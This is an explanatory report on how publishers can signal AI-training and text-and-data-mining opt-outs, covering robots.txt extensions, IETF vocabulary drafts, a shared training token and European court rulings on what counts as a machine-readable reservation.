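Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites for their owners, launched Content Signals in September 2025. It adds a new kind of line to robots.txt, with three categories: "search", "ai-input" for feeding content into a model when it answers a question, and "ai-train". The newspaper needs only this:

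```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

This version matches the newspaper's position almost word for word and also applies to future crawlers. It neither permits nor refuses grounding, because Cloudflare treats a missing category as neither permission nor refusal. The newspaper can refuse grounding by adding "ai-input=no". Cloudflare's definition of search covers links and short excerpts but excludes AI-generated summaries, so "search=yes" does not give Google permission to replace the article with a summary.

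A crawler skips any type of robots.txt line that its operator has not programmed it to recognise, and Sasson points out that Google's parser drops such lines. The crawler's software may therefore discard the newspaper's opt-out, however clear, before anyone evaluates it. *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), a draft with preferences for search and AI training, proposed the idea to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind the robots.txt standard. Individual proposals like this have no official standing there.

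Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher set licence prices as well as refuse permission. A line in robots.txt or an HTTP header directs crawlers to a licence file written in XML, a common format for structured documents. There, the newspaper could permit search, prohibit training, and offer a paid licence to anyone who wants more. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains that RSL's categories form a hierarchy: "all" covers automated processing in general and is close to TDM in EU law, "ai-all" covers any use by AI systems, and narrower terms cover training, input and indexing. A publisher can therefore reserve the whole legal category and still make an exception for search, which TDMRep's single number does not allow.

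Crawler operators have to do more work in return, since their software must follow the link and interpret the licence. In *LAION Round 2*, Paul Keller also worries that such systems will create intermediaries who charge for access to the open web. Newspapers that want to sell licences may see charging for access as the system's main attraction, while a small research group without a budget would have good reason to share his concern.

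The name "ai.txt" refers to more than one proposal. The start-up Spawning introduced a file of that name to let artists refuse the use of particular media types, and a "Do Not Train" registry of individual works. According to Open Future, by January 2026 neither appeared to be actively maintained, and Spawning's tools for them were no longer publicly available. In June 2026 *AI.TXT*, another individual draft at the IETF, proposed an unrelated file for training preferences, licence terms, attribution and rules for particular agents. A newspaper that published an ai.txt file in 2023 cannot assume that any developer looks for it.

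### Labels inside the file

The newspaper's photographs need a different kind of protection because other websites may republish them. All the signals above are location-based, meaning they apply to a web address. A work-based signal is part of the file itself, so it can stay with a copy published at another address.

Photographers and news agencies have long stored captions and credits in fields defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Its photo standard includes a "data mining" field developed by PLUS, a coalition for image licensing. A photographer can choose from several fixed values, including ones that prohibit all data mining, only the training of generative AI, or everything except indexing by search engines. The last of these is very close to "search yes, training no", but it covers only the photograph. Article text copied into an email or onto another site has no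 file to hold such a field.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a more elaborate system for images, video and audio. Software attaches a cryptographically signed record of who made a file and how it was edited. The creator can include a statement about four uses (data mining, AI training, generative AI training, and use as input to a model) and mark each as allowed, not allowed or constrained. The signature makes changes to the statement detectable, but it does not stop anyone from deleting the record. Open Future calls the specification mature and well documented, and best suited to media files that move through controlled channels, such as from a news agency to its customers. It is poorly suited to web pages whose content changes with every visit.

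### The dispute over a common vocabulary

A developer that wants to respect all these signals has to compare different systems' categories, such as "AI-train", "generative AI training" and "TDM", which differ in scope even where publishers meant the same thing. LAION, which the photographer sued in the Hamburg case, told the appeal court that machines can follow restrictions only if they can locate, understand and classify them without risk of misinterpretation, which requires shared terms. The argument served LAION's defence, but Keller accepts its technical point.

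The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) in January 2025 to write those terms. Its two main documents are a vocabulary draft, which defines the uses a publisher can allow or refuse, and an attachment draft, which specifies how to connect those choices to content. The work took far longer than planned, mostly because participants disagreed about what happens after training.

Early versions had a broad category for automated processing, which corresponded to TDM, and narrower ones for training. Participants argued more about "ai-use", a category for applying a model to somebody's content. It dominated the discussion at a July 2025 meeting, and several participants then called for its removal (Open Future, 2026).

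In September 2025 the group asked for final comments on its drafts and received fundamental objections instead. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes the most important one, that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". On this view, refusing "AI use" is like forbidding a company to process an article with the programming language Python. Search engines already use AI to understand queries and rank pages, so a newspaper that refused all AI might unintentionally remove itself from search.

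The objection is sound for ranking, but publishers mostly care whether readers still visit their sites, and an answer that replaces an article harms them whatever software produced it. The group therefore tried to define uses by their visible results, but by December 2025 only two terms remained in the vocabulary, and the group had not agreed on either. Keller, who co-edits that draft and wrote *LAION Round 2* and Open Future's survey response, said the work had largely stalled.

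It has since recovered somewhat. The September 2026 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, by Keller and Thomson, has three categories:

| Category | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training | `train-ai` | Using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model |
| AI Use | `ai-use` | Giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly |
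| Search | `search` | Selecting content and directing users to its location, with a link to the original and no summaries |

Publishers set each label to "y" or "n", and if they leave a label out, that preference counts as unknown. The newspaper would write "search=y, train-ai=n". The search category takes precedence over the other two, so Google could still train a ranking model on the articles, as long as it used the model only to produce links and excerpts of the permitted kind. This solves the problem of AI inside search engines, but the newspaper has to trust Google not to use the model for anything else.

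Keller and Thomson mark these definitions as lacking consensus. One open issue is whether a user who pastes a web address into a chatbot has "directly" provided the article at that address. If so, a newspaper's refusal of AI Use would not apply when a reader pastes in an article's address and asks for a summary. Chatbots with web access routinely handle such requests, so the answer matters a good deal to publishers.

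The vocabulary also no longer has a category for TDM as a whole. Its training category excludes models that perform only non-generative tasks, such as sorting articles by topic, but Article 4 covers copying for those models too. In Europe, a newspaper that wrote only "train-ai=n" would reserve fewer uses than the law permits, and a company could still mine the newspaper's archive to build a news classifier. The newspaper would need TDMRep, RSL or a differently worded reservation to refuse that.

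The IETF draft *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) lets publishers state their preferences in an HTTP header or a new robots.txt rule, both named "Content-Usage". Publishers can limit the robots.txt rule to certain paths, so the newspaper could refuse training for its articles and permit it for its press releases. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*, documentation from a vendor of website-auditing software, recorded in August 2026 that the draft had lapsed and that the only deployments were the authors' own demonstrations. As with Content Signals, developers have to add support for a new kind of line before the rule can have any effect.

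### The shared training token

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a way around that obstacle. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the grammar of robots.txt and puts a purpose where a crawler's name would normally stand:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The usual path rules apply, so the newspaper can add "Allow: /press-releases/" to make an exception. The new group should not break existing software, which assumes the unfamiliar name belongs to some other crawler and ignores the group. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) explains that Kelley chose the double underscore because some parsers match names loosely, and a real crawler's name is unlikely to begin that way.

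These lines express "training no" for every company that supports the token, with no list to maintain. They don't cover search or grounding. They also don't prohibit crawling, so a training crawler can respect the token and still download the article. If the newspaper wants to reduce the load on its servers, it must keep its rules for individual crawlers.

Site owners could easily overlook that an asterisk never matches the new token. Under Kelley's draft, a site that has not added the token by name has expressed no training preference, even if it has blocked all crawlers since 2023. Kelley's reasons are understandable, since many people block crawlers to save bandwidth and have no view on AI. But the draft defines only what the token means, and it cannot determine whether an older file is a valid reservation under Article 4. A developer who treated the lack of a stated preference under the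 draft as permission under copyright law would be confusing these two questions.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the same day. Their commitments, and Anthropic's, differ in scope and timing:

| Company | Commitment | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Honour the token, and treat it as a block on Google-Extended if the site has no explicit rule for that name | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Honour the token, plus training preferences for single pages and a separate preference for grounding | 1 February 2027 |
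| OpenAI | Honour the token and keep its existing robots.txt policy | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Support the token, with implementation already under way | No date |

*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) traces Anthropic's commitment to a message that Kelley sent to the working group's mailing list. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Meta has not committed to the token, although a spokesman said the company supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

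The same two lines will have different effects at Google and Microsoft. Google will treat the token as a block on Google-Extended, so the newspaper will also disappear from Gemini's grounded answers. Explicitly allowing Google-Extended would bring it back, but would apparently permit training too, because Google-Extended covers both training and grounding. Microsoft will treat the two uses separately, so the newspaper can refuse training and still allow grounding. It can also choose an intermediate setting that lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, draw on its articles but keeps them out of the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses.

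Websites that already opted out at Microsoft have to set a new preference. Since 2023 they have used two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI controls, but Microsoft will stop treating the tags as AI controls on 1 March 2027. If a page has no new preference by then, Microsoft will assume that it may use the page for grounding. Sasson points out a risk for sites that switch gradually, because once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on all the other pages. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that some sites can use a temporary setting during the transition, available from 15 December 2026 and expiring on 30 September 2027.

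### A standard by adoption

Alissa Cooper, who heads the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, thinks much of the coverage of these announcements left out important context. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), she stresses that Kelley's text is an individual draft with no formal standing. Anyone can submit one, and the IETF receives more than a thousand a year. When the companies announced their plans, the working group had agreed to pursue its vocabulary and attachment drafts but had not yet considered Kelley's. It may adopt the proposal, merge it into the attachment draft or leave it aside.

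Cooper also explains that this may not matter much in practice, because if the largest search and AI companies read the token and site owners adopt it, it can become the usual way to refuse training whatever the working group decides. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition for standards, called the companies' approach "the antithesis" of the standards process. His complaint has some merit, because the companies that must obey the signal also chose its scope. But the working group had spent nearly two years on the question without giving publishers anything that the large developers promised to honour.

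Springer also objects that the draft permits training unless a publisher refuses. In the EU, Article 4 sets that default, not Kelley, so another file format could not change it.

Cooper's criticism of the scope is harder to answer. The working group has mostly agreed on a definition of search, and Google and Microsoft control nearly all of the web search market. The two companies could have backed a second token so that the newspaper could state "search yes" and "training no" in the same file. Without it, the newspaper has to allow search by having no rule against Googlebot and Bingbot. Both companies say that refusing training will not affect ordinary search listings, so the result is much the same for now. But the newspaper still has no defined term that excludes AI summaries, and the industry's attention has been moving from training to the use of content in answers.

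Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the token "window dressing", though he saw some value in having one more control. According to Abu-Fadel, he noted that the companies had not promised to avoid material from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. If a supplier crawled the newspaper's pages before the newspaper added the token, or did not record the token with the pages, the developer may never know about the refusal.

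### When a copy leaves the site

Location-based signals don't follow a work to other sites. Suppose the photographer blocks all AI crawlers on her own site and licenses the harbour picture to a travel magazine, whose robots.txt allows all crawlers. If a reader then posts the picture on a forum, the forum's settings apply there. The photographer can't change either site's robots.txt, so a developer can obey both files and still collect a picture whose owner has refused.

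In a 2024 position paper for a workshop of internet engineers, OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the websites that show their work. The company had announced a tool called Media Manager that would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video across multiple sources and apply the creators' preferences. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) reported that the company had not released it as of January 2025. One former employee said, "I don’t think it was a priority." Recognising copies of a work across the web takes far more effort than reading a text file, and a company has little commercial reason to do it unless the law requires it.

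Some location-based signals last longer than others. The raw files in Common Crawl's archive keep each page's HTTP headers and HTML, so a developer who obtains them can still find a TDMRep header or meta tag. Common Crawl also publishes text-only versions, which drop the HTML and the tag with it. A robots.txt rule is never part of the page, so the developer has to look it up separately.

Ordinary processing often removes labels inside a file, although they are meant to stay with every copy. A website may shrink an uploaded photograph and discard its metadata to save space. A screenshot produces a new file with none of the original metadata. Training software usually converts pictures to a common size and keeps only the pixels and a caption, so anyone who wants to respect the label has to read it before that step. A crawler must also download at least part of a picture to find out whether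 its owner has forbidden the download. The EU's exemption for temporary copies may cover this brief check if the operator deletes the file immediately.

TDM·AI, a protocol from the company Liccium, is meant to keep an opt-out findable even when a work is copied to another site or loses its metadata. Software calculates a code from the content using the International Standard Content Code, which is designed so that similar files produce similar codes. The photographer registers the code of her harbour picture together with her opt-out. A developer who finds a resized copy on a forum can calculate its code, look for a close match in the registry and find her opt-out.

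Open Future considers the concept strong because it does not depend on who runs the website, but in January 2026 the protocol was not in active use. It needs a registry that can handle queries for billions of files, and somebody has to govern it. The registry would also have to deal with people who register works they do not own and decide how similar two pictures must be before an opt-out for one applies to the other.

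### When two signals disagree

Publishers who use several signals to be safe can contradict themselves. Within a single robots.txt group, the rule with the longest matching path applies, so "Allow: /press-releases/" overrides "Disallow: /" for that folder. There is no generally accepted rule for resolving conflicts between different signals.

Keller and Thomson propose applying the most restrictive preference. If any statement refuses a use, it counts as refused. If none refuses it and at least one allows it, it counts as allowed. Otherwise, the preference is unknown. They leave room for other ways of resolving conflicts, and a contract can override the result. If the newspaper has sold OpenAI a training licence, OpenAI can rely on it even though the website still displays a general refusal.

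The companies use other rules for their own products. Microsoft lets a page's tag or header override the site's robots.txt, so it could train on a page that permits training even if the site refuses it, which the restrictive rule would not allow. Google gives an explicit rule for Google-Extended priority over the shared token. By early November, OpenAI had not explained what it will do if a site blocks GPTBot but permits training through the token, or the reverse. Sasson advises site owners to keep the two consistent.

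A mistake in a signal can lead software to find no preference, rather than assume a refusal as a precaution. The syntax in the vocabulary draft requires lower-case labels, and a single capital letter makes the whole statement unreadable. If a newspaper writes "Train-AI=n", software therefore treats it as having expressed no preference. If the newspaper repeats a label with different answers, only the last one counts. A human reader would easily understand "Train-AI=n" as a refusal, so a court might have to decide whether such a mistake cancels an otherwise express reservation.

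Conflicts are most serious when the signals come from different people. The photographer's file may contain "prohibited" in its data mining field, while the travel magazine's site permits training. If her licence to the magazine covers publication only, the magazine cannot waive her reservation, and its permission applies only to material it controls. The rule that the most restrictive preference wins would protect her, but only if the developer reads both signals. A crawler that checks only robots.txt would miss her reservation.

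## What have courts accepted as machine-readable?

Courts in Germany, the Netherlands, Hungary and Denmark have ruled or commented on the form an opt-out must take. They disagree most about opt-outs written in plain prose, such as a ban on bots in a website's terms of use. In Germany and Denmark, a lower court was willing to accept prose, but an appeal court rejected it. Only the German case involved a dataset for AI, and the judges there did not have to decide whether anyone may train a model on the material.

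### The stock photo and the ban on bots

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, had licensed a picture to a photo agency, which displayed a watermarked preview on its website. Since at least January 2021, the agency had forbidden visitors to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site for any purpose, such as downloading, indexing, scraping or caching (point 18 of a list of restrictions).

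In the second half of 2021, LAION, a non-profit association, downloaded the preview while building a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. It took web addresses and captions from an existing American collection, downloaded each image, and used software to check whether the caption matched. It discarded the poor matches and published the addresses and captions of the rest, without the images. Kneschke sued for an injunction.

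The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 (LG Hamburg, 2024). It held that the download was a reproduction and that the exemption for temporary copies did not apply, because LAION had fetched the files deliberately and programmed their deletion itself. But the research exception covered the copy, and rightsholders cannot opt out of that exception. Because this decided the case, the court's comments on the general TDM exception are not binding, although they take up almost half of the judgment, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

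The judges considered building the dataset to be text and data mining (TDM), because comparing a picture with its caption yields information about the correlation between them. They left open whether the TDM exception covers AI training as a whole. Kneschke had argued that LAION's real aim was to help create competing pictures. The judges answered that building a dataset, training a model on it and generating pictures are separate steps, and that nobody can know while building the dataset what a future model will produce.

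The judges also thought the agency had reserved its rights expressly. LAION objected that the clause was older than the German TDM exception, which took effect in June 2021, and did not mention TDM. They replied that a rightholder need not have a particular statute in mind, and that a ban on all automated access to everything on a site is clear about what it covers. This reasoning should also help website owners whose robots.txt dates from before the directive.

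LG Hamburg equated "machine-readable" with "machine-understandable" and was inclined to accept an opt-out written only in natural language. Whether a machine can understand such a text depends on the technology available when somebody copies the work. The judges cited the AI Act, which requires model providers to identify opt-outs "including through state-of-the-art technologies", and reasoned that these technologies plainly include AI that understands written text. They knew that most legal scholars disagreed, but noted that LAION's own lawyers had apparently taken the same view in a 2023 article.

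### Publishers who blocked only some AI crawlers

A month later, on 30 October 2024, the Amsterdam District Court assessed robots.txt files, which crawlers can easily read. DPG Media, Mediahuis and the newspaper NRC had sued Knowledge Exchange, which trades as HowardsHome and runs a news monitoring service. Wolters Kluwer's *DPG Media et al vs. HowardsHome* reports that DPG Media and Mediahuis together hold over 90% of the Dutch commercial online news market. HowardsHome used the publishers' RSS feeds, which are lists of new articles that websites publish for software to fetch, and offered snippets, thumbnails and links.

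The publishers based their claims against HowardsHome on their press publishers' right, copyright and database rights. HowardsHome pleaded several exceptions, including the one for text and data mining, and the publishers replied that they had opted out. According to *DPG Media B.V. v Knowledge Exchange B.V*, a case summary by the international law firm CMS, HowardsHome answered that the publishers' robots.txt files excluded only certain AI bots and were not a valid opt-out against its own service. The court found the files insufficient and dismissed the publishers' claims.

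The probable reason is that the directive requires publishers to reserve their rights "expressly". A rule for GPTBot is an instruction to OpenAI, and it doesn't establish that the publisher also wanted to exclude a Dutch news monitor like HowardsHome. The publisher may well have wanted to block AI companies and admit everyone else. Although software could read the publishers' files, the publishers had not stated a refusal that covered HowardsHome.

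AI developers can read the ruling in two ways. On the narrow reading, a file that names GPTBot is still a valid opt-out against OpenAI, but not against a company whose crawler is missing from it. On the broad reading, a list of unwelcome crawlers is not a reservation at all, because Article 4 lets rightholders reserve a use of their works and does not mention excluding particular users. The broad reading would leave the publishers unprotected even against the companies they named. The court did not need to go that far to decide the dispute, so the narrow reading is more convincing.

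The Amsterdam court also differed from Hamburg on the form an opt-out must take. According to TechnoLlama's *Can a Dutch case about RSS teach us anything about AI copyright?*, it accepted that copying from a public RSS feed can fall under the TDM exception, but required the opt-out to be machine-readable. Gauci's *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code* (2025) reports that the judges treated recital 18 as a binding instruction and gave metadata and tags as examples of suitable means. They did not require one particular technical standard. The judgment is a first-instance decision about news monitoring, so a court deciding an AI training case may draw on it but does not have to follow it.

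### Robots.txt as an objection to indexing

On 3 December 2024, the Budapest Court of Appeal ruled in a case about a search engine that had indexed a website. According to Lawenda, the court treated robots.txt as a machine-readable objection, the form Hungarian law requires for an opt-out. Gauci adds that the court regarded large-scale scraping and indexing as TDM.

If indexing is TDM, the robots.txt rules that site owners have written for search engines since the 1990s can have effects in copyright law. That supports the view that an ordinary block can be a valid reservation even if its author never thought about AI. This support is limited because the court was dealing with a search engine, and people have always understood robots.txt as a way to keep search engines out. A developer could still argue that an old block on all crawlers was meant to limit server costs, not to prevent training.

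### A privacy policy in HTML

The most generous decision came from the Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court on 22 October 2025. BoligPortal, the operator of a Danish website, wanted to stop ReData from scraping its data. BoligPortal had opted out in its general data and privacy policy, which was linked at the bottom of the front page and explicitly prohibited crawling, scraping, and text and data mining.

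The policy was an ordinary web page, so its text was in the site's HTML code, where both people and software could access it. According to HLC's case tracker entry *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court)*, this was enough for the court to find the opt-out machine-readable. The court ordered ReData to stop scraping the site and using the data it had already collected. It did not order ReData to delete the data, because BoligPortal had applied only for a preliminary injunction, which protects a claimant until a full trial.

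On this reasoning, practically any sentence on a public web page is machine-readable, since every browser and crawler receives it as HTML. The condition would then exclude little besides text in images or behind a login. The directive's legislators presumably meant to require more than that when they singled out machine-readable means for online content.

### What the Hamburg appeal court required

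Kneschke appealed, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg rejected his appeal on 10 December 2025. The court agreed that the research exception covered the download, but it also applied the general TDM exception, which the lower court had left open, so the opt-out became part of the decision. Kneschke could rely on the agency's reservation because he had used the agency to market his pictures, but the reservation did not have the required form, according to the court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025).

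Like the lower court, the appeal judges regarded the comparison of picture and caption as TDM. They reasoned that even if the match were not a correlation, it would be another kind of information, which the statutory definition also covers. They did not decide whether the later training of generative models also qualifies. Under the three-step test, they counted in LAION's favour that it had copied the picture only internally, that it was not a commercial operator, and that a valid opt-out could have prevented the copy.

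According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, software could capture the agency's clause, which appeared in both the terms of use and the website's source code. But the court considered a reservation machine-readable only if software could also interpret it, so that an automated process would leave the content alone. The judges based this requirement on the German legislature's stated aim that TDM of online content should be able to run automatically, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog of the law firm DLA Piper.

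Lawenda reports that the judges described the requirement as open to any technology and listed robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion. They also did not permanently rule out opt-outs written in prose. They asked what software could do in the second half of 2021, and noted that generative AI systems able to understand text well enough only came out at the end of 2022.

The clause's vague wording also hurt Kneschke's case. The appeal court accepted that its general ban on bots covered LAION's automated download. But because the clause did not mention TDM, software had to understand language to recognize that it excluded TDM. A clause with the words "text and data mining" might have done better, since even a simple program can search for a fixed phrase. LAION had argued at first instance that a valid reservation needs at least specific keywords such as these.

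Paul Keller, who analysed the judgment for Wolters Kluwer, sums up the standard as "machine-actionable". He doubts that a court would reach the same result if the same facts had arisen in 2025. The judgment establishes that this clause was not machine-readable in 2021, but it is much weaker guidance on a similar clause today.

### Who has to prove what

The date mattered so much because of how the appeal court divided the burden of proof. Anyone who relies on the TDM exception has to prove that its conditions are met, including that there was no valid opt-out. Because it is hard to prove that an opt-out did not exist, the rightholder must first say that there was one and describe it, which can include the facts that made it machine-readable.

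Kneschke could show that the clause existed, but not that software could have understood it in late 2021. He had told the regional court that an AI service had recognised the clause and that tools such as WebOpt-Out could find such reservations, but what tools could do at the time of the lawsuit is weak evidence of what was possible three years earlier.

The Hamburg regional court also saw signs in LAION's own software that LAION already had suitable technology in 2021. The appeal judges disagreed, as heise online's *AI Training* reports, because a program that can compare pictures with captions cannot necessarily evaluate long terms of use. They were right, since matching a photo of a dog with the word "dog" is much simpler than working out whether point 18 of a contract forbids a download.

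A rightholder with a robots.txt file or a TDMRep header can easily meet the burden of proof, because a dated copy shows both the reservation and its form. A rightholder who relies on prose may need an expert on the history of language technology. The defendant usually holds the best evidence of what its software could do, which gives well-organised developers an advantage.

### Denmark changes course

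On 12 May 2026 the Danish Eastern High Court overturned the injunction against ReData. HLC's *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)* reports a standard very close to the one from Hamburg. Software must be able to both capture and interpret the opt-out, so that "the automated processes typically used in scraping" recognise it and refrain from using the content. BoligPortal's privacy policy did not meet that standard, and ReData could rely on the TDM exception.

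In one respect, this ruling sets a stricter standard for prose opt-outs than the Hamburg judgment. BoligPortal's opt-out explicitly named text and data mining, so nobody had to work out whether a general ban covered it. The scraping also appears to have been recent, because the lower court ordered ReData to stop "further scraping" in October 2025, when language models could easily read a privacy policy. Judging from the tracker's summary, the appeal court seems to have measured the opt-out against ordinary scraping software rather than the best AI available. If that inference is correct, a rightholder in Denmark can't rely on progress in language models until scrapers routinely use them to read opt-outs.

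The decision concerned only the preliminary injunction, and HLC lists a further appeal as pending. Even so, a second appeal court, in another country and for a different kind of content, adopted almost the same standard within five months.

Few courts elsewhere have ruled on the question. In December 2025, Keller counted only two national courts, in Amsterdam and Denmark, that had dealt in substance with the form of an opt-out before the Hamburg appeal. Lawenda's November 2026 survey of the law in five countries includes no decision on the question from Poland, the Czech Republic or Slovakia.

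### Capturing, interpreting, acting

The courts have given "machine-readable" three meanings of increasing strictness:

- **Software can capture the text.** The Danish lower court was satisfied with this, and almost any web page would pass.
- **Software can work out what the text means.** The Hamburg Regional Court leaned towards this view, under which prose qualifies once language technology is good enough.
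- **Software can act on the text without human help.** The Hamburg and Danish appeal courts require this, and the Amsterdam court's demand for an opt-out that automated systems can detect and process comes close to it.

If a language model can reliably conclude that a clause forbids TDM, a programmer needs only a few more lines of code to make the crawler skip the site. The appeal courts' standard therefore excludes prose opt-outs only as long as an earlier step, such as finding or interpreting the clause, is unreliable or missing from normal practice. Interpretation itself was the obstacle in late 2021, but in late 2026 the obstacles are more likely to be errors, cost, and that most crawlers never open the page with the terms.

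### Does it matter that AI can now read the terms?

The Hamburg Regional Court gave the fullest defence of accepting opt-outs written in prose. Besides relying on the AI Act, it argued that it would be unfair to let developers build ever more powerful systems for understanding text without requiring them to use such systems to find objections. It also emphasised that Article 4 balances developers' interest in mining data simply and with legal certainty against rightholders' interest in protecting their works simply and effectively. The court thought that accepting only the format easiest for developers would tilt this balance in their favour.

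The fairness argument is persuasive against a company that builds large language models, but less so against everyone else who uses the exception. *Kneschke vs. LAION* points out that not everyone who trains AI is building a model that can understand text.

Both sides can cite Recital 18, because it requires machine-readable means for online content but counts terms and conditions among them. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais has called the regional court's view "contrary to Recital 18", as Lawenda notes. The opponents' best answer to the example of terms and conditions is that the terms may contain the reservation as long as somebody also encodes it for software. That reading is possible, but it makes the example almost pointless, because the code alone would make the reservation machine-readable.

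A related objection relies on the EU's open data directive, also from 2019. According to one of its recitals, software must be able to identify and extract machine-readable data easily, and the objection is that prose fails this standard. LG Hamburg doubted that the term must mean the same in both directives, because the open data directive obliges public bodies to publish information and does not balance competing private interests. A Polish court would have more difficulty reasoning this way, because Poland's copyright act refers to the definition in the country's own open data act. Plain terms of use would probably fail there, however well language models can read them.

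In *AI and copyright*, Begoña González Otero, a lawyer at the firm Garrigues, argues that opt-outs written in prose are not reliable for mass processing because software has to work out their meaning. She adds that nobody could verify compliance if it depended on a language model's probabilistic interpretation. Two models may interpret the same clause differently, and the website owner cannot know in advance which one a developer will use.

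The cost of evaluating websites' terms is a real problem but easy to overestimate. LAION processed billions of pictures, but a website normally has one set of terms for all its pictures, so a developer could evaluate each site once and store the result. Finding the terms is harder. LAION worked from a list of image addresses, so it would have had to find the right page on every site, often among several versions and languages, and check it again whenever the owner changed it.

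Some evidence suggests that software can do much of this today. In October 2026 Lawenda sampled 8,000 sites in each of five countries and automatically scanned up to two linked terms or legal pages per site for opt-outs from TDM or AI training. Blind labelling confirmed 54 of the 59 pages the scan flagged. That is good enough for a study, but if a developer had skipped every flagged site, about one in twelve of those sites would have been skipped wrongly. The result also provides little evidence about clauses like the photo agency's, which mention neither TDM nor AI.

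The Hamburg Regional Court also addressed an objection, which it attributes to the legal scholar Hamann, that the argument for accepting reservations written in prose is circular. A developer who uses AI to look for reservations is already analysing text automatically, and so needs the TDM exception to find out whether the TDM exception applies. The judges replied that copyright law restricts copying, not analysis. A crawler can check a page using short-lived copies that the exemption for temporary copies permits. This reply is sound as long as the crawler does not store the page.

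Tying the test to the date of copying is awkward even for those who accept opt-outs written in prose, because nobody can name the day on which an old clause becomes machine-readable. The results are especially odd for LAION's dataset. Whether LAION's own downloads were lawful depends on the technology of 2021, but if a company uses the dataset's links to download the same pictures in 2026, a court would presumably judge that copying by the technology of 2026.

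As a compromise, Gauci proposes requiring a machine-readable reservation for content on the open web but accepting a human-readable statement for material behind an access control. He worries that a strict rule would favour large publishers who can encode their reservations. But his compromise would do little for small creators, because they mostly publish on the open web, where he would still require a machine-readable reservation.

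### Five signals under six decisions

Courts have ruled on only a few kinds of opt-out, but their reasoning allows some predictions about others. The table assumes that a website owner publishes a single signal and that an AI company's training crawler copies a work in late 2026. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferences, and the rest follow from what the courts wrote.

| Court | Plain-language terms | robots.txt block of one named crawler | robots.txt block of all crawlers | TDMRep value of 1 | Content Signal "ai-train=no" |
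|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, 2024 (passing remark) | Probably valid | Valid against that crawler only* | Valid* | Valid* | Valid for training* |
| Amsterdam District Court, 2024 | Probably invalid* | Insufficient against crawlers not named | Probably valid* | Probably valid* | Probably valid for training* |
| Budapest Court of Appeal, 2024 | Unclear* | Valid against that crawler only* | Probably valid* | Probably valid* | Probably valid for training* |
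| Danish Maritime and Commercial High Court, 2025 (interim, overturned) | Valid | Valid against that crawler only* | Valid* | Valid* | Valid for training* |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, 2025 (not final) | Invalid for copies made in 2021; open for 2026 | Valid against that crawler only* | Probably valid* | Probably valid* | Probably valid for training* |
| Danish Eastern High Court, 2026 (interim) | Invalid | Valid against that crawler only* | Probably valid* | Uncertain* | Uncertain* |

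A robots.txt file that blocks all crawlers works well as an opt-out because it is easy to process and covers every bot. Its weakness is that it does not mention text and data mining, but both Hamburg courts accepted a general ban on bots as sufficiently clear, and blocking all crawlers means much the same. A serious drawback is that the owner's site also disappears from search engines that obey the file.

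It is uncertain whether TDMRep and Content Signals qualify in Denmark because the court referred to processes "typically used in scraping". Many crawlers check robots.txt, but fewer look for a TDMRep file or recognise a Content Signal line. If the Danish court meant that typical scrapers must already recognise a signal, the industry could defeat any new opt-out by declining to support it. A more sensible test would be whether an ordinary scraper could recognise the signal with a reasonable amount of programming. Both signals would probably pass, because each has a fixed, published syntax that software can read without interpreting prose.

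A website owner who wants to rely on the existing decisions would do best to combine signals, such as a general reservation in code against text and data mining, a robots.txt block for each known AI crawler, and a sentence in the site's terms that expressly mentions text and data mining. Relying on the sentence alone is risky, but it is easy to add and would help in a court that follows the Hamburg Regional Court.

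### The case before the Federal Court of Justice

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026 (I ZR 281/25). The court reviews whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not retry the facts. Presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed at the hearing that the download was a reproduction, according to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a news agency report published by Unternehmen-Heute. He also stressed that the case concerns only the creation of the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained a model with it.

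Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not carried out TDM, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The German statute supports LAION on this point. It defines TDM as the analysis of "one or more" works, according to the court's announcement of the hearing in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). But the directive does not contain those words, so Kneschke can still argue that the German definition is too broad.

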